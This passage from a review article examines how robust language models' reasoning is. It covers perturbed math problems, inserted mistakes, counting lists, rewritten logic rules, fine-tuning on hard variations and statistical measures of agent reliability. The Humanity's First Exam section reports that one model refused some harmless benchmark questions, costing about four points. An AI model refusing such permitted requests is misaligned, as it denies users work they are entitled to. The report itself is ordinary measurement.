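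The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the model continued from its own altered text and from another model's.

| Model | No inserted mistake | Mistake in its own text | Mistake in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

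The small models almost never recovered from a single mistake, while R1 usually did. QwQ recovered much better in text it had written itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking depends on starting in its usual style.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and found much the same for arithmetic. A false equation reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60%, and larger models' accuracy by much less. Changing the units lowered accuracy somewhat even in mid-sized models. For example, one solution gives a jogging time as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes, and the question asks for hours. The statement is true, so the model has no error to correct, but the conversion is harder.

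The models recovered almost completely in the largest of these experiments. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models by interrupting each model's own correct reasoning at five points. They inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or text from Wikipedia, or made other changes. Each model continued from each interruption eight times, and in most cases the majority of the answers were still correct on nearly every problem. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after five successive wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

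The recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". Normally, about 15% of the sentences in the models' reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after an interruption. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content lowered the share to about 7%. Rewording also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, and seven of the nine models then wrote 22–62% less. Models may therefore rely partly on the style of their reasoning to catch mistakes, and rewording can disrupt this even when the content stays the same.

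These results make slips a plausible explanation for failures in models that rarely check their work, but probably overstate how well models catch their own mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could solve. They also inserted the mistakes, and a model may find its own more convincing. A model can catch a false overtime rate by checking the question, but to catch an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi, it has to work out where every disk was at that point.

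### Counting cities and chemicals

Few tasks have less room for content to matter than counting. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, gave four models lists of cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers or symbols. Vertical bars separated the items, none appeared twice, and all of them counted. The lists ranged from fewer than ten items to several hundred. The measure was the *semantic gap*,

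Δ(m) = max over classes e of Acc(m, e) − min over classes e of Acc(m, e),

where Acc(m, e) is the accuracy of model m on lists of class e. A model that counts 70% of the city lists correctly and 40% of the chemical lists has a gap of at least 30 points. The table gives the gap in percentage points for ordinary lists and for two controls.

| Model | Ordinary lists | Question names the separator | Tags around each item |
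|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

According to the abstract, frontier models vary by over 40%, but only o3 does. The figures are consistent with 80 lists per class. With that many, a model equally good at all six classes would still show a gap between its best and worst by chance, of up to about 14 points on average. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could therefore be mostly noise, although the researchers report that similar classes caused trouble across models. The gaps for o3 and Claude are too large to be mostly noise.

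The two controls show that o3 and Claude could tell where one item ended and the next began. Most models were also better at copying a list with tags around each item than at counting it. However, a chemical name takes about 41 tokens and a city about three, so a list of 100 chemicals is much longer than a list of 100 cities. Ríos-García and colleagues also compared lists with the same number of tokens, and the gap persisted or grew. But 1,000 tokens hold roughly 300 cities or 24 chemicals, so the models had different numbers of items to count. Length can't be the only cause, since models found short symbols surprisingly hard and coped well with longer phone numbers.

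It is less clear that *meaning* makes the difference. When the researchers scrambled the tokens within each item, which destroys most of the meaning, the results changed substantially. But when the question also named the separator, the results were much the same for scrambled and ordinary lists. In the appendix, the researchers take this as a sign that the models respond to the distribution of tokens rather than their meaning. A procedure that depends on token patterns is still an unreliable way to count, but it may be wrong to say that it depends on "content".

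The wrong answers suggest that the models often didn't count at all. For every model, more than half of the wrong answers were multiples of ten, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. A model that answers 600 for a list of 587 has probably estimated. Asking o3 for more reasoning hardly changed its accuracy and tended to widen the gap, which is the opposite of what the slips explanation predicts.

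Two further experiments provide weaker evidence. The researchers compared versions of the open model Tulu-2-13B that differed only in the data used for further training, none of it about counting. Accuracy on phone numbers was 20% before this training and 21%, 25% or 30% after it, depending on the data. But two training methods applied to the same data differed by as much as seven points, so part of this spread is probably noise. In the other experiment, models had to submit each list with its length and could use Python to count. Accuracy rose, but the gap also widened. Python counts cities and chemicals equally well, so the problem must be how the models used it. For example, they may have skipped it or made mistakes copying hundreds of items into the code.

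Other studies give mixed evidence on whether content affects performance. Changing the setting of a 2-SAT puzzle made little difference, and neither did changing the names in GSM-Symbolic. But in LGMT, replacing names with letters, which also removes background knowledge, caused many contradictory answers. Content seems to matter for some models and tasks, but there is no good evidence that it is the main reason models fail on variations.

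### Whether the models reason

Some researchers conclude from such failures that the models don't really reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues described the models' behavior as pattern matching, and Ríos-García and colleagues write that language models "do not implement algorithms; they approximate them". On this view, a model isn't counting if its procedure works for cities but not for chemicals.

Others think the models use a real method but carry it out unreliably. This is roughly how Lawsen explains the Tower of Hanoi results and how Długosz and colleagues explain most of the drops on GSM-Symbolic. Silver and colleagues add that even models without special reasoning training sometimes correct themselves, which suggests that the training strengthens an ability the models already had.

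Those who deny that models reason have to explain why some models recover from mistakes. A model that only continued familiar text should continue a wrong solution as readily as a right one. The small models nearly did, but R1 went back to the question and fixed the mistake. Skeptics also have to explain why later tests have weakened some of their best evidence, such as the audit that removed nearly all of the drop caused by distractors.

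Those who blame unreliable execution have to explain failures that aren't random. If slips were the only cause, we wouldn't expect a model to put less effort into a harder puzzle, to make its first error earlier when the puzzle is larger, or, in o3's case, to have trouble with particular kinds of list. The most severe errors in LPDS, such as copying the alphabet 26 times because it has 26 letters, look more like the result of a confused plan than of a good plan badly executed.

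Part of the disagreement is about words. If an algorithm must give the same result whatever the content, then people who miscount a long list don't follow one either. Nwadike and colleagues propose a definition that researchers can test more directly. Reasoning, in their account, is a search in which the solver chooses each step, and decides when to stop, according to what it has found so far. In symbols, each state depends on the one before,

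sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁),

and the solver picks fₜ after seeing sₜ₋₁. It stops at the first state that meets the goal for the given problem. They therefore want researchers to judge whether the written steps are valid and whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. By this standard, o1-preview showed some reasoning when it wrote more for puzzles that required more backtracking, and reached a limit when it stopped doing so.

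AI systems now prove research-level theorems, and computers have checked some of the proofs. Anyone who calls this pattern matching has to explain what reasoning would add. AI can succeed at this and still fail simple variations partly because the failures often come from different models than the proofs do. Most of the models in these studies are small or more than a year old, and recent ones handle grade-school arithmetic well. But recent models still fail in some cases, as GPT-5.4 did on questions with stacked negations.

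The two tasks also reward different things. A proof has to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance and a computer can recognize a valid proof, 500 attempts will find one with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

In a robustness test, every failure counts, and the model usually gets one attempt and nothing to check its answer against, so even rare slips lower the score.

This explains occasional failures, but not why a model gets a particular variation wrong every time. Testers can tell the two apart by sampling many answers to each failed variation. If most answers are right, the failure was probably a slip, and taking the most common answer would fix it. If nearly all are wrong, the cause lies in the variation, and changing the numbers, the wording and the subject one at a time should help identify it.

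## Training models on hard variations

A developer who has found variations that a model fails can train the model on them. Mondorf and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. They took variations that the model had answered wrongly during their search, up to 100 per template, and ranked all 8,694 by difficulty score. They divided the ranking into easy, middle and hard thirds of 2,898 variations each, and trained a separate copy of the model on each third. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts a model's weights to make given responses more likely, in this case the templates' worked solutions.

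The model had failed all of these, so an "easy" failure here means a wrong response that stays close to the model's usual correct ones.

The full test set contains 990 other variations from the search, including many that the original model had solved. The researchers also used three groups of 133 variations that that model had failed, so it scores 0% on them by construction. The last column gives accuracy on the 100 GSM8K problems from which the templates were made.

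| Training data | Full test set | Easy failures | Middle failures | Hard failures | Base problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Easy third | 72.9% | 78.2% | 60.2% | 36.8% | 79% |
| Middle third | 81.1% | 75.9% | 85.7% | 53.4% | 88% |
| Hard third | 83.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 86% |
| Random mix | 86.2% | 80.5% | 88.0% | 72.9% | 88% |
| 20% easy, 30% middle, 50% hard | 88.2% | 86.5% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 91% |

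Training on the easy third corrected 58% of the failures in the three groups but raised the full score by less than four points, so it must also have caused the model to fail many questions it had previously got right. The original model got 686 of the 990 questions right. Correcting 58% of its 304 failures would bring the total to about 860, but the trained model got only 722. It therefore failed about 140 of the questions the original had got right, or one in five. The same calculation gives about 110 for the hard third and 80 for the best mix. The fall on the base problems from 86% to 79% fits this, though a change of seven questions in 100 would be weak evidence by itself.

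These estimates are rough because the three groups add up to 399 failures, but the full test set has only 304. The groups must overlap or include questions from elsewhere.

### Hard examples or a good mix

The paper's main text compares only the three thirds and concludes that harder variations give more consistent gains. The random mix, reported only in the appendix, beat the hard third by three points. The best mix beat the random one by two points, or 20 questions out of 990. That advantage is uncertain because the researchers tried ten mixes and only four did better than random.

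The best mix had its clearest advantage on the hardest failures, with 83.5% against 72.9%. This is a difference of only 14 questions in a group of 133, but the other training runs support it. Accuracy on that group rose steadily with the share of training data from the hard third:

| Share from the hard third | Accuracy on hard failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37–56% |
| 20–30% | 68–75% |
| 50–70% | 82–83% |
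| 80–100% | 86% |

Mixes may also have helped by covering more templates. Mondorf and colleagues seem to have ranked all the variations together rather than within each template. If some templates tend to produce higher difficulty scores, the hard third contains mostly those templates and the easy third mostly others. A model trained on the easy third would then do badly on hard failures partly because it had seen few examples of the templates they came from.

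On the finance templates of FinChain, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 60.1% after training on the easy third, 64.4% after the middle third and 64.6% after the hard third. The last two differ by one question out of 900. Training on the hard third corrected only 46.9% of the easy failures, compared with 68.5% for the easy third. A random mix reached 69.9%, and the best mix reached 72.1%. The best mix had the same proportions as on GSM-Symbolic, so its advantage is less likely to be luck.

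Other research disagrees about whether hard examples are better. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found gains of up to 47% from training on the 10% of examples that a model failed most often, and only 3–15% from easy examples. They used GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, and training makes it more or less likely according to

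Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If one of five answers is right and earns 1, it gets a value of 2 and the four wrong ones get −0.5. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The model soon gets all five right on easy questions, so hard ones remain useful for longer.

But questions can be so hard that a model never solves them. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) applied GRPO to small Qwen models in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% on MATH after training on the three easier levels and 36.6% after training on all five. Leaving out the two hardest levels even raised its score on the hardest problems, from 12.5% to 14.9%. Supervised fine-tuning partly avoids this, because the model sees a worked solution even if it could never have found one.

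Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, also used supervised fine-tuning. They sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, based on the results of thousands of models, and trained on one level at a time. Gains were largest at neighboring levels, and training on the hardest questions often did not improve results on easy ones. For Llama models on GSM8K, training on one level did not transfer to most others. In the LPDS experiment, by contrast, training on the hard third corrected 74% of the easy failures. A likely reason for the difference is that the LPDS training and test questions came from the same templates.

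### New numbers in familiar templates

Mondorf and colleagues trained and tested models on variations of the same templates, although they write that they split the data "by template" into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, which normally means that no template appears in both training and testing. The test set contains ten variations of each of the 99 usable templates. Seventy percent of those templates, or 69, could supply at most 6,900 training variations, but there were 8,694. The training data must therefore have come from at least 87 templates, all of which were also in the test set. The FinChain figures have the same problem. The researchers most likely split the variations within each template.

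The experiment shows that a model trained on up to 100 worked solutions to the shrimp problem gets better at shrimp problems with other numbers. The search produces many variations that differ only in the cook's name or the food, so unless the researchers removed these, some test questions may have had the same numbers as training questions. The 100 base problems also belong to the same templates, so none of the reported tests uses a new kind of problem.

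This is still useful to a company that needs to do the same tax calculation thousands of times with different figures. But the model's gains could all have come from learning 99 procedures, and its reasoning on other problems might be no more robust than before.

### A test of logical invariance

*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* concerns robustness to reworded rules rather than new numbers, and uses short, generated deduction problems. In one, Aurora studies cinema and doesn't collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema appreciates film history, and if Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. So she contributes to film preservation.

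A program then keeps the facts and rewrites the rules using double negation, De Morgan's laws or *material implication*, which turns "if P, then Q" into "not P, or Q". In the mixed version, it picks one of these at random for each step. The model has to label a statement true, false or uncertain.

OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of problems when given the mixed version instead of the original. This was about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the original twice. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version from 67.7% to 70.4% but lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

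The researchers argue that extra difficulty is not the main cause, because models also get some problems right in one rewritten version and wrong in another. Between the mixed and material-implication versions, o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. If difficulty were responsible, they would expect most changes to go from right to wrong. But the 1.7-point gap between those figures is the difference in o3's accuracy on the two versions, so it shows only that they are about equally hard, and both could still be harder than the original.

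Some of the rewrites are also ambiguous. One begins "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks" and ends "or she contributes to film preservation". If "It is not the case that" applies to the whole sentence, the sentence means she does *not* contribute, which reverses the answer. The comma before the last part favors the intended reading, but a model that chose the other reading would not have made a logical mistake.

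### Training with a diagram of the logic

The researchers' training method, LoGIST, gives the model a *decision diagram* along with the text. This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in TRUE if all the premises can hold together and in FALSE if they can't. For Aurora, it has four questions:

1. Does she contribute to film preservation? If not, FALSE.
2. Does she appreciate film history? If not, FALSE.
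3. Does she collect videodisks? If so, FALSE.
4. Does she study cinema? If so, TRUE, and otherwise FALSE.

As long as the questions come in a fixed order, equivalent premises always produce the same diagram, however oddly the text words them.

A small neural network, the encoder, turns the diagram into a single embedding. The researchers trained it by *contrastive learning*, which moves the embeddings of diagrams with the same structure closer together and those of other diagrams apart. They then froze the encoder and trained the language model with extra layers that use the embedding. At each of these layers,

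new hidden state = old hidden state + tanh(α) × u,

where u is a vector computed from the embedding and α is a learned number that controls how much it counts.

The 1,500 training problems used only plain "if … then" rules, so every rewritten form in the test was new to the model. The table shows how LoGIST changed the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 900 test problems. PPO is another kind of reinforcement learning.

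| Training method | Answers that change on the mixed version | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0% → 15.8% | 68.3% → 69.3% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% → 13.9% | 71.0% → 70.8% | 61.8% → 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% → 16.6% | 70.2% → 73.0% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

Consistency improved far more than accuracy, partly because the model repeated its mistakes more often. With PPO and LoGIST, it gave the same answer to both versions of 86.1% of problems but was right on both versions of at most 64.2%, so it repeated a wrong answer on at least 21.9%. Without LoGIST, it did so on at most 18.3%, based on the published figures. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a training method that rewards consistency only when the answers are also correct, which avoids encouraging repeated mistakes.

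Accuracy also rose by one to four points in all ten comparisons on two other benchmarks, ProverQA and FOLIO (which human experts wrote). The language models had trained on each benchmark's own problems, but the encoder was trained only on the synthetic ones. The encoder's contrastive training seems to improve accuracy. With GRPO, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.0% on the mixed version without LoGIST, 59.5% with an untrained encoder and 62.0% with a trained one.

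### The diagram gives away the answer

LoGIST supplies the diagram at test time as well as in training, and the diagram's first question is about the fact to be judged. In Aurora's diagram, answering "no" to that question leads straight to FALSE, which means that she contributes in every situation where the premises hold. The other three questions aren't needed to reach this conclusion. The program that builds the diagram has in effect already solved the problem, and the gains may come from traces of the answer in the embedding.

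If so, the models used those traces poorly. When the researchers wrote the diagram out in the prompt, Llama with supervised fine-tuning scored 63.9% on the mixed version, barely above the 63.5% it scored without a diagram. It also changed its answers more often, on 21.3% of problems instead of 19.0%.

In another test, the original Llama model translated the text into logic, and the program built the diagrams from its translations. Only 73.6% of the translations had the right structure, but accuracy with GRPO was 65.6%, close to the 66.8% with perfect formulas. LoGIST can therefore work without hand-made logic. But an ordinary solver given the same translations would probably have answered about 74% of the problems correctly, more than the trained model.

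### How to tell whether a model has learned the logic

Fine-tuning on LPDS variations gives a model practice in carrying out familiar procedures with new numbers, and afterwards the model works without outside help. LoGIST instead teaches a model to use an outside description of the logic that doesn't depend on the problem's wording. The researchers don't report repeating the test with α set to 0 after training, which would show whether the model has also learned to recognize equivalent rules in the text.

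LPDS still needs to be tested on templates that the model has never seen. Holding out 15 templates with ten variations each would give 150 questions. If results on the same template have a correlation of 0.5, those questions would give only as much information as about 27 independent ones, with a standard error of roughly eight points. The researchers could get a better estimate by repeating the training with different templates held out each time, until every template had been used once for testing. They could also train on GSM-Symbolic and test on FinChain, since they already have both.

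All the training sets in the experiment consist of failed variations, so another useful comparison would be a model trained on variations it had already solved. If worked solutions to these helped just as much, the gains would come from seeing the templates' procedures, regardless of how difficult the examples were.

Robustness to new wording has to be tested separately. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared ways of training models to respond alike to different phrasings of an instruction. Two of the methods, which push the model's predictions or hidden states for those phrasings closer together, produced gains on the training data that did not carry over to the test data. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its researchers trained 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution,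 always with the same prompt wording. They then rephrased the request as a question, put its numbers in a data format, or added a remark about the weather. The trained models did better with their worst wording than the untrained models did with their best.

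## Measuring reliability for models that work with little oversight

Training on hard variations can make a model more accurate, but whether it should be allowed to work unchecked depends on what happens to its mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases. They point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if its output is final.

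A model that works unattended should be judged by how often its wrong results go uncaught on the inputs it receives in actual use, and by how much harm each one does. No benchmark measures this directly, and the same model can look much more reliable on one common measure than on another.

### Averages, worst cases and repeated success

Suppose two models each try four variations of the shrimp problem, six times per variation. Model A solves three of the variations every time and the fourth twice. Model B solves each variation five times out of six. Both are right on 20 of 24 attempts.

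| Measure | What it estimates | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (pass@1) | one attempt is right | 83% | 83% |
| Worst case | one attempt at the worst variation is right | 33% | 83% |
| pass@4 | at least one of four attempts at a variation is right | 98% | 100% |
| pass^4 | all four attempts at a variation are right | 75% | 33% |
| Family pass@4 | at least one of 16 attempts, four per variation, is right | 100% | 100% |
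| Family pass^4 | all 16 attempts are right | 0% | 1% |

If c of n attempts at a variation are right, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. For Model B, n is 6 and c is 5. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts, and five of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates on average when there are few attempts. Family pass^k is the product of the pass^k values of all the variations in the family.

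pass@k suits tasks where something can recognize a correct answer, as a proof checker does. If nothing can, extra attempts only produce more answers to choose from, and pass^k is more informative.

Family pass^4 is close to zero for both models, though they need different remedies. Taking the most common of several answers would correct most of Model B's errors, but it wouldn't help Model A with its fourth variation. The worst-case score, which is the lowest of the four variation scores, distinguishes the models but is noisy. With six attempts per variation, it partly reflects bad luck, and adding variations can lower it but not raise it.

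### When failures are not independent

Suppose a model is right on 97% of attempts. If its failures are independent, it will get four attempts in a row at a problem right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and twenty in a row 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time. If it instead always solves 97% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass^20 is 97%. Real models fall between these extremes, so average accuracy alone doesn't determine pass^k.

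A system with a high pass^20 can still make mistakes in a day's work, because pass^k measures repeated success on one task, while a system that handles 20 insurance claims faces 20 different ones. Suppose the system fails on 3% of claims overall. If claims arrive at random, the chance of handling all 20 correctly is 54%, whether every claim has a 3% chance of failure or 3% of claims always fail and the rest always succeed. If hard claims tend to arrive together, days with no mistakes and days with many mistakes both become more common.

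Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Programs checked that the agent had changed the right records and no others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to fail, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times (0.665²⁰), so its failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Its chance of completing 20 different tasks drawn at random from this benchmark, with one attempt at each, is still about 0.03%.

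The open model Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% in all 20. About half its attempts fail, so a developer would need to be able to tell which ones succeeded to get a lot of work out of it.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November, presents a benchmark that combines repeated attempts with variations of the same question. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, grouped into 136 families. Each family has a seed question and three variations that keep its logic. In one question, the model has to name the color of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. More than half of the questions include an image. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question, without tools.

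| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
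| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to be right. Small differences between models grow under this stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind under the stricter rule. About 4 of those 29.4 points came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures because the questions are harmless.

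Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they got at least one answer right in nearly every family. This is weak evidence, because one success in 16 attempts is enough, even if the model never solved one of the four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same on "at least one of four" as on "all four", so nearly all its losses come from about 11 questions that it got wrong almost every time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

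Failure on one question is a weak predictor of failure on the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly. If its results on the four questions in a family were independent, it would get all four right in 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of families, close to the actual 80.5%. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one. In school arithmetic, by contrast, results cluster strongly by template. One reason for the difference may be that most of the wrong answers here were errors of visual perception, and a new picture can hide or overlap different objects even when the task is the same.

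Extra reasoning helped far more with text than with images. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score for whole families fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They used seven models to choose the variations in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after they finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't chosen to defeat those models. But newer models may share the weaknesses of the older ones.

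It is also unclear how easy the variations are for people, because the researchers tested people only on the seed questions. Four people tried each seed, and the researchers dropped a family if fewer than three of them solved it. On the remaining seeds, people's answers were correct 90.8% of the time, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the whole benchmark. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. It had passed the researchers' own review, but a test with people would show whether it is elementary.

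### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

Real users also make typing errors. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied answer-preserving changes of this kind to eight existing benchmarks. The table shows the percentage-point drop in accuracy for the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, split words or extra spaces | Symbols or blank lines around the question | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
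|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The abstract's figure of about 21% seems to be the small Llama model's drop with symbols or blank lines. Typing errors matter more for deployment, because they affected every model and users can't avoid them. The reported drops are somewhat inflated, because they come from the most harmful of several changes, and which change does the most harm is partly chance. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

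A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a buyer shouldn't choose between similar models on the basis of one wording. Any change in order counts, even two closely matched models swapping places, so the figure doesn't show that weak models often overtook strong ones.

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of the same question.

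The share due to wording was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so this share also includes any random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound.

The share of variance due to wording is a poor measure of how reliable a model is. Suppose one model always solves 98% of questions and solves the other 2% under half of the wordings. Wording accounts for about half of the variance in its results. Another model always solves 50% of questions, never solves 40%, and solves the remaining 10% under half of the wordings. Wording accounts for only about a tenth of its variance, even though five times as many of its answers depend on wording. A developer should therefore look at the share of questions whose result changes with the wording.

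### Agents over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen much faster. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. An agent that goes from always failing a task to always completing it therefore gains nothing on this measure, though its user gains a great deal. Slow progress here is compatible with much faster progress on pass^k.

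The agents handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide a rare but disastrous action.

Other tests suggest that consistency varies greatly between models and tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran agents five times on 467 long tasks involving calls to software services. The strongest models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points when all five runs had to succeed, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one success in five runs, but only 12 of those had five successes. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet's results varied between runs of the same task on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of runs and on 46.0% of a 50-task subset in another, so the measure of consistency can itself be unstable.

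Repeating runs is not a substitute for testing more tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu (2026), *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, the variance of an agent's average score is

(τ² + σ²/N) / M

for M tasks with N runs each. Here τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and σ² measures how much results vary between runs of one task. More runs reduce only the second term.

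Repeating each task can do little to make an average more precise, as the results for Claude Opus 5 on the business tasks show. Its average had a standard error of 1.9 points after 20 runs of each task, and the formula implies about 2.1 points with a single run. Running 10,140 different tasks once each would have taken the same number of runs and given an error of about 0.5 points. But a tester who runs each task once can't estimate pass^k, so the right balance between tasks and repeated runs depends on what the tester wants to measure.

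### How often hard cases occur

An average score reflects real use only if it weights each level of difficulty by how often it occurs. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 40% of hard ones. If 5% of inputs are hard, it fails on 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75% of all inputs. If 20% are hard, it fails on 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 16%. The failure rate more than doubles even though the model is the same. Each additional percentage point of hard inputs raises the failure rate by 0.55 points.

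A developer therefore has to know how common hard inputs are, and more runs on the wrong mix of tasks won't reveal that. The developer should group inputs by something visible in them, such as the size of the numbers or the quality of an image, to be able to count the past queries in each group. The groups in a robustness curve can't provide the weights, because they are all the same size by design.

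A search can't provide the weights either. It proves that failures exist, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter them, and neither do the drops that Mondorf and colleagues measured with LPDS. If a search finds 200 different shrimp problems that a model fails, and all 419,200 variations are equally common, the failure rate is at least about 0.05%. The search sets no upper limit on the failure rate, and for the engineering templates with trillions of variations, even the lower limit is practically zero.

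### When no failures turn up

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if a model gets all 300 randomly drawn cases right, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a failure.

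The rule assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same mix as real use. Suppose a model solves 50 variations of each of 100 templates. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.06% for these 5,000 cases. But if variations of a template tend to succeed or fail together, the test may provide little more information than 100 independent cases would, and the limit is closer to 3%. Searched cases don't count towards n.

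Testing alone is not a practical way to confirm very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A developer who needs comparable safety from a language model has to limit the damage its mistakes can do, for example by capping payments or requiring approval for deletions.

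### A test protocol

The following procedure deals with the main problems in the studies so far.

1. **Set the standard first.** Choose the failure rate that would rule out deployment before seeing any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing minimum results in advance and keeping the measures separate, since a good average could otherwise hide an unacceptable weakness.
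2. **Verify the variations.** Check every answer key with a second method, and give a sample of the variations to people who haven't seen the originals. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left after testing their seed questions on people, and an audit then removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguity or wrong answers.
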